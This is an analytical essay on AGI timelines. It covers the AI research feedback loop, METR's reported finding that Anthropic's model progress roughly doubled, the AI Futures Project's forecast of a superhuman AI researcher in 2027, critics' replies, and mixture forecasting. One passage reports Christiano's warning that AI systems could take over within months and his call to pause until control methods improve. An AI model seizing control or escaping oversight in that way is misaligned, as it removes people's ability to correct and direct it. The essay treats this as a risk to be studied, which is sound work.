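A good short-range forecasting record also might never settle when general AI will arrive, because two people could make identical forecasts for next year's tests, score equally well every year, and still disagree by decades about general AI. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, who had a median of around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that general AI is several decades away. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much those scores have to do with general AI.

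The scores so far are evidence against late forecasts for general AI that assumed slow progress in mathematics or programming. They provide little evidence against a forecast of 2060 based on the belief that models can't learn a job over many months, because none of these questions tested that.

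## Evidence in autumn 2026 that AI is speeding up AI research

Benchmark scores give only indirect evidence of how soon better models will arrive, but in November 2026 forecasters got more direct evidence from inside a leading company. METR reported that Anthropic had improved its models about twice as fast over the past year as before, and guessed that Anthropic's own AI was now the main reason. Five days later the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. Critics doubt that AI caused most of the speedup, and that faster AI research will soon produce AI that can do everything else.

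### How the loop could run away or stall

AI that does AI research should speed up the development of better AI, which could then do more of the research. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, mentions economic models in which this loop produces many years of progress in months. Others expect much less. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see AI's role in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

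How far the loop goes depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose AI does all the research, and the company's stock of chips stays fixed. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^((1 − r)/r)

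times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 21% less time than the last, and progress runs away. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, so progress slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

Experiments make a runaway harder, because researchers have to test their ideas and the tests need chips. A model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research represents this with a simple formula:

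software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If the compute available for experiments is fixed, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by only 46%, and r must exceed about 1.8 (1/0.55) for progress to keep accelerating on its own. However, better algorithms can also reduce the compute an experiment needs. If that falls as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the threshold for r returns to 1.

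The formula doesn't include two other limits. Chip factories take a long time to build, even if research on algorithms speeds up. Some knowledge also comes only from real-world events, so an AI that needs the results of a drug trial or a year of sales has to wait for them, however many copies of it are running.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but accepted the use of Anthropic's models at no charge, mostly for data analysis. However, it could not freely use the company's internal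 systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed to put many benchmarks on one scale. The method estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, so that the model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

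where a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Such an index can keep rising after models reach the top of the older benchmarks, as long as harder ones still separate them.

METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). LessWrong user dprkay reworked METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and put the recent slope at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

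The interval covers statistical error but not the choice of method. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR judges overall that progress is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

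METR also guessed that AI was causing perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, though it thought factors other than AI helped start it in late 2025. Its researchers found that AI still could not, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's staff described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

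Most of the evidence behind these judgments is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts of future models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that finding or behind the 80%. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

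### How far to trust "twice as fast"

"Twice as fast" means gaining twice as many index points a year, but the size of a point depends on a statistical assumption about how scores rise with ability. Fithian's analysis of time horizons found that equal-looking steps in task length were not equally hard for AI, and the same could be true of steps on this index. Scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to the maximum, so fewer and fewer tests determine the newest models' index scores.

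What looks like a faster trend could also be a one-time jump. In the spring, Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Anthropic's sudden progress came from building a much larger model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as big. Building a larger model makes new abilities arrive sooner, but a company can't keep growing its models that fast. At the time, Todd thought this explanation was more plausible than AI having made the researchers much more productive.

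Scores for public models alone still fit a one-time jump fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models make this explanation harder to defend, because they continued to improve quickly after the jump. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) But the data also fit a jump followed by faster progress. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the slope afterward was 1.63 times the old one, which is still an acceleration but smaller than METR's 1.9.

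AI progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, and people devised the training methods behind those models. A change in the rate of progress therefore isn't enough to establish its cause. METR's comparison period began in March 2024 and falls mostly after o1, so the old rate was already fairly fast, which makes the new rate more impressive.

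METR's record makes its judgment more credible. In May, METR (2026) criticized the argument in an Anthropic risk report, even though it agreed with the conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

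Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up its research. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may like rapid progress, but Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to AI doubling the rate of progress, which is a reason to report a lower figure. In a public report that August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as large but still short of a doubling. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early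 warning threshold in July. Anthropic's public statement, at least, therefore did not exaggerate the speedup.

Overall, the evidence suggests that a real acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but its size is very uncertain. The evidence for the estimate that AI causes 80% of the acceleration is much weaker.

### From a speedup of 1.9 to a forecast of 2027

To use METR's result, the AI Futures Project had to isolate the part of the speedup that comes from AI. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate exceeds that rate by 0.9. If AI causes 80% of the excess, AI makes progress

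1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use 1.7. The same sum with other values shows how much depends on the two inputs.

| Overall speedup | AI causes 80% of the excess | AI causes 50% of the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.5 (low end of METR's interval) | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
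| 2.8 (high end) | 2.44 | 1.90 |

A speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 is about five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. It is also far above what the project had expected less than three months earlier, when even the fastest of its model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

A result this unlikely under a model can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose a forecaster fully trusted the model's 4%, and thought METR would report a speedup this large 80% of the time if it were real and 15% of the time if it were not. After seeing the report, the forecaster should put the probability that the speedup was real at only about 18%. The project's members evidently trusted their old model much less than that. They listed several possible mistakes in it but came to no firm conclusion.

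Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in several ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about their own speedup | Mid-2028 |
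| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that software alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Rerun the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date because it includes further acceleration from automation and the surviving runs usually start with an AI that already has good research taste. When the project also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later because AI's contribution grew more slowly between those two points than in most of the surviving runs.

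The forecast in the first row gives 2027 by assuming only that progress continues at its recent rate, with no further speedup in the loop. This makes it the most robust of the six, though any doubt about the recent rate applies to it too. The others are less independent than they look, because several depend on what Anthropic has published about its own work, and the same small group chose the inputs.

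All of the project's forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo expected a SAR sooner than anyone else in the group did, and he gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, which he considers only a serious possibility.

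### Christiano and Patel

After METR's study, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gave three days of talks and then an interview to Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon, and that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. He wants developers to pause until methods for controlling AI, and security against theft and misuse, are much better. His warning, which relies partly on the feedback argument, is about what could happen and doesn't give a median date for general AI.

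Patel's new forecast, superintelligence by 2030, is a bigger change from his earlier view. In 2025 he doubted that AI would soon learn on the job. METR's study didn't test that, but it is indirectly relevant, because if AI really is speeding up research, researchers should find a way to give models that ability sooner, even if nobody yet knows how. A date of 2030 also leaves a few years for that search, unlike 2027. Christiano's warning depends much more than Patel's forecast does on the acceleration continuing without a break.

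### Do the researchers really work ten times faster?

If AI nearly doubles the overall rate of progress, it must speed up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the redacted material.)

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms supply a share s of normal progress and compute keeps to its usual growth, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast. That is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra allows for 2 to 3.
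2. Labor is only one input to better algorithms, along with experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its trend, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup must keep growing just to hold progress at the new rate. Cotra therefore guesses that the figure is now about 10.

A tenfold speedup of this kind increases output much more than making a team ten times larger, because large teams have to divide and coordinate their work. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labor acceleration, and describes it as how many times faster people without AI would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to be as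 useful as they are with AI. Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure.

Karthik Tadepalli doesn't believe the staff's figure of 12. He first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but changed his mind over the next two weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he notes that the 12 came from informal polls in which employees clicked emoji under a message. He tests a lower figure, 7, by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI.

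In Greenblatt's formula, making labor 7 times faster multiplies the pace of software research by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Losing 91% of the experiment compute would cancel that gain. Losing 98% of the researchers would also cancel it if a team's effective speed grows with the square root of its size, since 1/7² is about 2%. Tadepalli suspects that few people at Anthropic would accept either loss in exchange for the faster labor.

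When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its people, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, both answers imply that AI makes labor only about 1.3 times faster. That would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%, far below METR's 70%.

The OpenAI answers are probably too low for this purpose because they leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. They also come from a different company, but they are better evidence than emoji responses. People who have just finished a week's work in a day remember that day and forget the meetings and failed experiments that took as long as ever. METR itself treats the polls as very loose evidence, and in May it criticized an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and poorly framed questions. Counting output has similar problems.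 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in spring 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

Cotra and Tadepalli therefore disagree about how much AI speeds up labor. If the speedup is near a factor of 10, AI can account for most of Anthropic's acceleration, but if it is nearer 2, something else must have contributed a good deal.

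### More chips for experiments

Tadepalli's candidate explanation is experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use chips to try out ideas before a big training run. In Greenblatt's model, having twice the usual amount of experiment compute makes software progress 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast, even if AI adds nothing. Overall progress is then 1.24 times as fast, because software supplies only about two thirds of it.

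Anthropic also had good reason to buy more chips, because each extra chip for testing ideas becomes more valuable when researchers get through ideas faster. Keeping the experiment budget on its old trend while staff sped up would have wasted their time. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. With METR's main estimate, that would put AI's contribution below 1.45 instead of at 1.72.

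This argument is based on incentives, since Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's experiments. METR's published findings don't settle the matter. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic stopped that part partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

The dispute is partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the speedup too. Whether the speedup came from research labor or from chips still matters for a forecast, because every new model can supply more and better research labor, while a chip budget can't keep doubling ahead of its trend. The AI Futures Project can answer that its simplest method doesn't depend on the cause. The recent rate gives a SAR in 2027 if whatever produced it lasts another year,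 and spending on experiments may well last that long. Tadepalli's point is a stronger objection to forecasts in which the loop keeps accelerating.

Tadepalli finds more evidence at Google DeepMind that help from AI is not yet decisive. Many observers, including him, had written DeepMind off because they thought OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models for helping with research. If that help were now decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. But its new Gemini models do very well on benchmarks, even though its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. A possible answer, from the forecaster Peter Wildeford, is that the companies' best models are unreleased, so public models don't show who is ahead. Tadepalli accepts that a gap between the companies' internal models probably remains, which makes this a fairly weak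 part of his case.

### From AI research to everything else

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would not necessarily be general AI. Tadepalli's first objection is that METR's study is only about AI research and has no bearing on the next step, from a SAR to TED-AI. People with late forecasts usually doubt this step because they expect AI to need data from fields where collecting it is slow or expensive.

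The probability of TED-AI in 2027 is the chance that a SAR arrives that year multiplied by the chance that TED-AI then follows before the year ends. Someone who puts the first at 60% and the second at 70% should give TED-AI 42%, while someone who agrees on the first but puts the second at only 10% should give it 6%. METR's study could change the first probability for both people without changing the second. Tadepalli finds it plausible that there is an obstacle between a SAR and TED-AI, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to join the debate.

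Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe such an obstacle in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they don't assume that automated research will lead to superintelligence. They also expect the timing of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on AI's abilities.

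The gap exists because reinforcement learning works best where a program can grade the result immediately. For a hiring decision or a business strategy, the first signs of success may take a year to arrive, and even then nobody can be sure that the decision caused them. Cotra called this problem the effective horizon length in 2020. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are therefore evidence of great ability at tasks that a program can grade, and they may have widened the gap.

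AI research lies between the two. An experiment returns a number, such as a loss or a benchmark score, so an AI can learn a lot about designing and running experiments from quick feedback. Choosing a research direction is harder to grade, because the results may take months and a good choice can still fail. METR's finding that progress has doubled on well-specified tasks, while AI still can't make the most important contributions alone, fits this pattern. Epoch AI's comparison is weak evidence for the same pattern. The only one of its four measures that did not accelerate gives models just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. However, Epoch had only about a year of data on that measure from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration.

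People who expect 2027 can reply that closing the gap is itself a research problem, and that a SAR would work on it faster than anyone does now. It could train models to judge open-ended work, build realistic simulations, or find ways to learn from far fewer examples. Mowshowitz expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI because a company that has one can use it to build better AI. This argument is convincing where the obstacle is a poor training method, but much less so where nobody has collected the necessary information yet, because a faster researcher still has to wait for a patient to recover or a product to sell.

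The AI Futures Project and the three authors disagree about whether skill learned on checkable problems, together with better methods that AI finds, will be enough for work whose results arrive slowly. Their disagreement is only partly about AI research.

### Erdil's longer timeline

Ege Erdil questions both the feedback loop and its predicted effects. In April 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu, a fellow founder of Mechanize, appeared in the episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* of Patel's podcast. They expected AI that could replace remote workers in about 2045 or later, and doubted that an intelligence explosion, a runaway version of the loop, was plausible. They expected explosive economic growth once AI could do most work, but rejected the idea that software research would produce it first and by itself.

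Erdil gave his reasons that month in an Epoch AI essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. Algorithms have improved as compute has grown, and he doubts that research labor alone could have produced that progress or could continue it. Abilities that seem easy to people, such as common sense and staying on course through a long task, may be harder for machines than mathematics. On this view, AI still needs many improvements in algorithms, chips, data and the wider economy, and these have to advance together. Erdil and Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", a name that would single out one input and overlook the changes in trade, finance and transport that made horsepower useful.

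Events since then have weakened part of this case. AI now stays on course through much longer software tasks than it did in early 2025, and METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up even though its training compute did not grow faster. The claim about mathematics has held up very well, since AI now proves famous theorems but still struggles with messier work.

In a later exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at over 50%. Kokotajlo's odds were at least four times Erdil's (more than 1, against 0.25), but the gap is still much smaller than their reputations suggest. Erdil is regarded as the skeptic, yet a 20% chance of something that would transform the world within a few years is alarming by most standards. The typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI less than a 2% chance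 per year over the same period, though that forecast was for a different event and predated METR's study.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether plentiful AI labor can make up for scarce chips and data. Greenblatt's formula assumes that more labor always helps. With experiment compute fixed, a thousand times more labor still makes software research about 45 times faster. If labor can't substitute for experiments, however, extra labor stops helping once every chip is busy, and the feedback loop stalls however clever the AI researchers are. Kokotajlo can reply that researchers with better taste learn more from each experiment.

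METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck slightly favors Kokotajlo's view. But it applies to a company where people still direct the research and AI speeds up labor perhaps tenfold at most. A bottleneck that appears only at a hundredfold speedup would not have shown up yet.

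## How to state a forecast that turns on one open question

A forecaster can follow the argument between Kokotajlo and Erdil closely and still not know which of them is right. They may also not know the answer to the bigger question behind it, whether present methods will reach AGI without a further conceptual advance. Sarma and colleagues call this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. A forecaster who is unsure of the answer has two forecasts, one for each answer, and readers can't work out either from a single date.

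### Two forecasts and a weight

A mixture forecast keeps the two apart and weights them:

P(by year t) = p × P(by t if present methods suffice) + (1 − p) × P(by t if they do not)

Here p is the forecaster's probability that present methods suffice. The calculation is the same as averaging two people's probabilities, but in a mixture forecast one person holds both views and can change p when new evidence comes in.

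Suppose, with invented numbers, that if present methods suffice, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any year when it hasn't arrived already. If they don't, researchers have to find something new first, and the yearly chance is only 2%. The chance of AGI within t years is then 1 − 0.8ᵗ if present methods suffice and 1 − 0.98ᵗ if they don't. The table starts from the end of 2026 and gives the two cases equal weight (p = 0.5). The last column shows a single smooth curve with a constant yearly chance of about 8%, which gives it the same median as the mixture.

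| Within | If present methods suffice | If they do not | Mixture | One smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years (2030) | 59% | 8% | 33% | 28% |
| 10 years (2036) | 89% | 18% | 54% | 56% |
| 20 years (2046) | 99% | 33% | 66% | 81% |
| 40 years (2066) | Over 99% | 55% | 78% | 96% |

The smooth curve is a tolerable summary for the first ten years but a bad one after that. It gives a 4% chance that AGI is more than 40 years away, while the mixture gives 22%. It also puts the chance of AGI within the next four years five percentage points too low.

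Giving a single date is even worse, because three very different dates correctly summarize the same beliefs. In this forecast, the most likely year is 2027, the median is 2035, and the average is about 2054.

### A median that neither view supports

The 2035 median is an odd date to plan around, because by then AGI will probably either be several years old or still be a long way off. The chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2034 is 83% if present methods suffice and 15% if they don't. The chance that it arrives in the three years from 2034 to 2036 is about 10% on one view and 5% on the other.

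Suppose AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032 if present methods suffice, and between 2050 and 2070 if they don't, with every year in each range equally likely. If the probability that present methods suffice is 52%, the median arrival year is 2032. If it is 48%, the median is 2050. Few people could defend a choice between those two probabilities, yet it moves the median by 18 years.

Yearly chances of 20% and 2% produce the same effect, but less sharply. At p = 0.7 the median is 5 years away, and at p = 0.3 it is about 17 years away, though neither conditional forecast has changed. Two people who agree about everything except p can therefore publish dates 12 years apart. A revised date is also hard to interpret by itself, because it can reflect different changes of mind that call for different evidence. When Patel brought his forecast forward in 2026, he may have become more confident in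 present methods, or come to expect faster progress whatever the methods, or both.

### What five years without AGI would show

Suppose 2031 ends and AGI has not arrived. If present methods suffice, five such years had a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. If they don't, the probability was 0.98⁵, or 90%. Bayes' rule gives the new weight:

p = (0.5 × 0.33) / (0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.27

Five years have passed, and the median has moved back 16 years, from 2035 to 2051. Under the smooth 8% curve, it would have moved back exactly five, because someone using that curve has no weight to revise in light of the wait.

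The rule is simpler when stated in odds. Each year without AGI multiplies the odds that present methods suffice by 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82. One such year lowers p from 0.5 to 0.45, which is too small a change to conclude that present methods won't suffice. Ten such years would lower p to 0.12.

The more the two conditional forecasts differ, the more a forecaster can learn from years without AGI. If the yearly chance of AGI if the methods are sufficient were 5% instead of 20%, five years without AGI would lower p only to 0.46. A forecaster who believes the methods work but expects chips or money to run short around 2030 should include that in the conditional forecast now. Someone who first mentions the shortage in 2031 can use it as an excuse never to lower p.

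The overall hazard rate also falls, from 11% in 2027 to 7% in 2032 and 4% in 2037. The rate within each case stays the same, but the forecaster becomes surer of being in the slow case. Cotra's 2022 forecast had a falling hazard rate because of limits on spending, but doubt about sufficiency would produce one even if money were unlimited.

### How long to wait for an idea nobody has had

Forecasters can base the 20% figure on trends in compute, time horizons and research speed. The 2% figure is harder to justify because it depends on when an advance that nobody can yet describe will come.

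Davidson (2021) offers a method for cases like this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He forecasts the arrival of AGI, by which he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest, and who heard each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not arrived. He then asks what probability that person should give to AGI arriving in the years ahead.

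Davidson treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses a probability for the very first year, and lowers it as failures accumulate:

chance in the next year = 1 / (n + 1/first-trial probability)

where n is the number of failed years so far. (This is the version Davidson mostly uses. A further setting controls how fast the estimate falls.)

He gives the example of a traveler in an unfamiliar country who has seen ten dry days. If the traveler first gave rain a 1 in 2 chance each day, the estimate falls to 1 in 12. If the traveler started at 1 in 50, it falls only to 1 in 60, because ten dry days are no surprise to someone who expected little rain. For the same reason, the long failure to build AGI is weak evidence against it for anyone who always thought it would be hard.

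For AGI, Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1 in 300. By the end of 2020 he counts 64 failed years, so the chance for 2021 is 1/(64 + 300) = 1/364, or about 0.27%. The chance of failing in every year from 2021 to 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

The result depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability of 1 in 300. An older rule, by the mathematician Laplace, sets this probability at 1 in 2, which would have meant a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research. Davidson instead uses four reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to suggest a rate. The right-hand column shows the result of his formula for each one.

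| What AGI is compared with | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field set out to build | 1 in 300 to 1 in 50 | 4% to 12% |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | About 6% |

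Davidson considers the top row the most relevant. It lists 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. All of them are successes, which he tries to correct for. The conjectures have the best data but are, in his view, the least relevant to AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak.

Measuring effort in researchers' working years instead of calendar years raised his estimate of the chance by 2036 to 8%, and measuring it in compute raised it to 15%, because both were growing fast. After combining these estimates and assigning a 10% chance to AGI being impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. Accounting for the fact that AGI did not arrive by 2025 lowers the 8% to 4.6%.

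A commenter on the explainer *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* calls the method useless because no year of research was a clear-cut "first trial" and nobody could give one a sensible probability. The complaint is fair if the trials are taken literally. But a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of success within the first hundred years, and people can argue sensibly about whether that is right for a large, well-funded field. Davidson also accepts that the chance of success isn't really constant. When he modeled AGI as a series of steps, the yearly chances were much lower at first, but after about 50 years they were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

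Davidson himself lists a more serious weakness. His method leaves out all evidence of how close AI is and how fast it is improving. That makes 4.6% a poor forecast of AGI in December 2026, when there is so much of that evidence. His method better suits the part of the mixture in which present AI methods fall short, because there may be very little such evidence for that part.

The date chosen for the start of the search can matter as much as the reference class. Suppose the missing capability is learning on the job. A forecaster might say that serious work on this problem for language models began in 2023, and give the first year a 1 in 20 chance of success. After four failed years, the chance is 1 in 24 for 2027 and 30% within ten years. If the forecaster instead counts the work since the late 1980s on networks that forget old skills as they learn new ones, the number of failed years is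 nearer 40, and the chance falls to 1 in 60 for 2027 and 14% within ten years.

A cruder estimate starts from how often the field makes conceptual advances. Since 2012, neural networks have had perhaps three that could count: the deep networks that began winning image-recognition contests that year, the transformer design of 2017 that underlies nearly all large language models, and the reasoning models of 2024. That is about one every five years, or a 20% chance each year. If one in ten such advances would close the gap to AGI, the yearly chance of closing it is 2%.

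The forecast also depends on how many advances are missing. If one is missing and has a 10% chance of being found each year, the chance of having it within ten years is 65%. If two are missing and nobody can start on the second before finding the first, the chance of having both falls to 26%. Davidson's own multi-step models don't lower his estimate for 2036. With two requirements, it rises slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4%, because he assumes only that something is still undone and holds the chance for the first hundred years fixed, which moves probability from the early decades to the later ones. To justify a later date, a forecaster has to argue from the state of the field that several steps remain.

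### Can anyone date a discovery in advance?

The philosopher Karl Popper would have objected to any such forecast. He argued that the growth of knowledge influences history and that nobody can predict that growth by rational methods, so nobody can predict the course of history. His key claim, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow," because anticipating it would mean knowing it today.

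The physicist David Deutsch tells Walker in *Against Bayesianism* that someone forecasting energy supplies in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could produce energy. Even a forecaster who somehow knew that nuclear power was coming might have expected it to replace fossil fuels, and would have missed the environmental movement that turned against it. Deutsch calls it prophecy to say that people will solve a problem within so many years. He also rejects using base rates to put probabilities on future catastrophes, except where a good explanation supplies the figure, as it does for asteroids from the asteroid belt.

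Forecasting when AGI will arrive doesn't require knowing future discoveries in advance, which is what Popper ruled out. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a set. The article's main reply is that Popper's premise is true only by definition. Nobody can now know what nobody yet knows, but people can still predict that researchers will find an answer. Davidson's figure for conjectures is a timing forecast of this kind. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year, and calculating this didn't require a proof.

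However, that figure has since stopped being a good guide, which supports Deutsch. At 1 in 170 a year, about one of 100 open problems would be resolved every 20 months, but by djbinder's count, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed in six months of 2026. The rate described people doing mathematics without much help from machines, and it failed when that changed. A base rate for conceptual advances in AI could fail in the same way if AI takes over the search for them.

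Popper and Deutsch give forecasters a good reason to treat their rates as tentative, but declining to give a rate doesn't remove the need for one. A university that plans its courses for 2036 as if AGI won't exist by then is acting on a low probability whether or not anyone writes it down. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarizes a talk in which Deutsch said that AGI is inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it is imminent. Deutsch could call that a conjecture based on an explanation and refuse to attach a number, but it still implies that AGI is unlikely next year.

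### When the answer is neither yes nor no

Another objection is that the question "do present methods suffice?" has no clear answer. The next advance may be as hard to classify as reasoning models were. It might be a better form of memory, for example, which some researchers would call a new method and others would call engineering.

A third case deals with most of this. Sarma and colleagues divide technical opinion in a similar way and attach dates to each position. The weights and yearly chances below are invented to roughly fit those dates.

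| Case | Weight | Yearly chance | Dates in Sarma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods suffice with small improvements | 40% | 20% | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Deep learning works, but needs targeted innovations | 35% | 5% | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Deep learning hits fundamental limits | 25% | 1% | 2050s or later |

With three cases, the chance of AGI is 31% within four years, 52% within ten and 67% within twenty. With two cases, it was 33%, 54% and 66%. The objection is right about the question, but with these numbers it hardly changes the forecast, because the three cases cover much the same range as the two did.

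The extra case changes how the forecast responds to evidence. After five years without AGI, the weight on the top row falls to about 20%, and the middle row becomes the most likely, at 42%. A forecaster with two cases would have moved all the lost weight to "present methods fail" and might have stopped watching.

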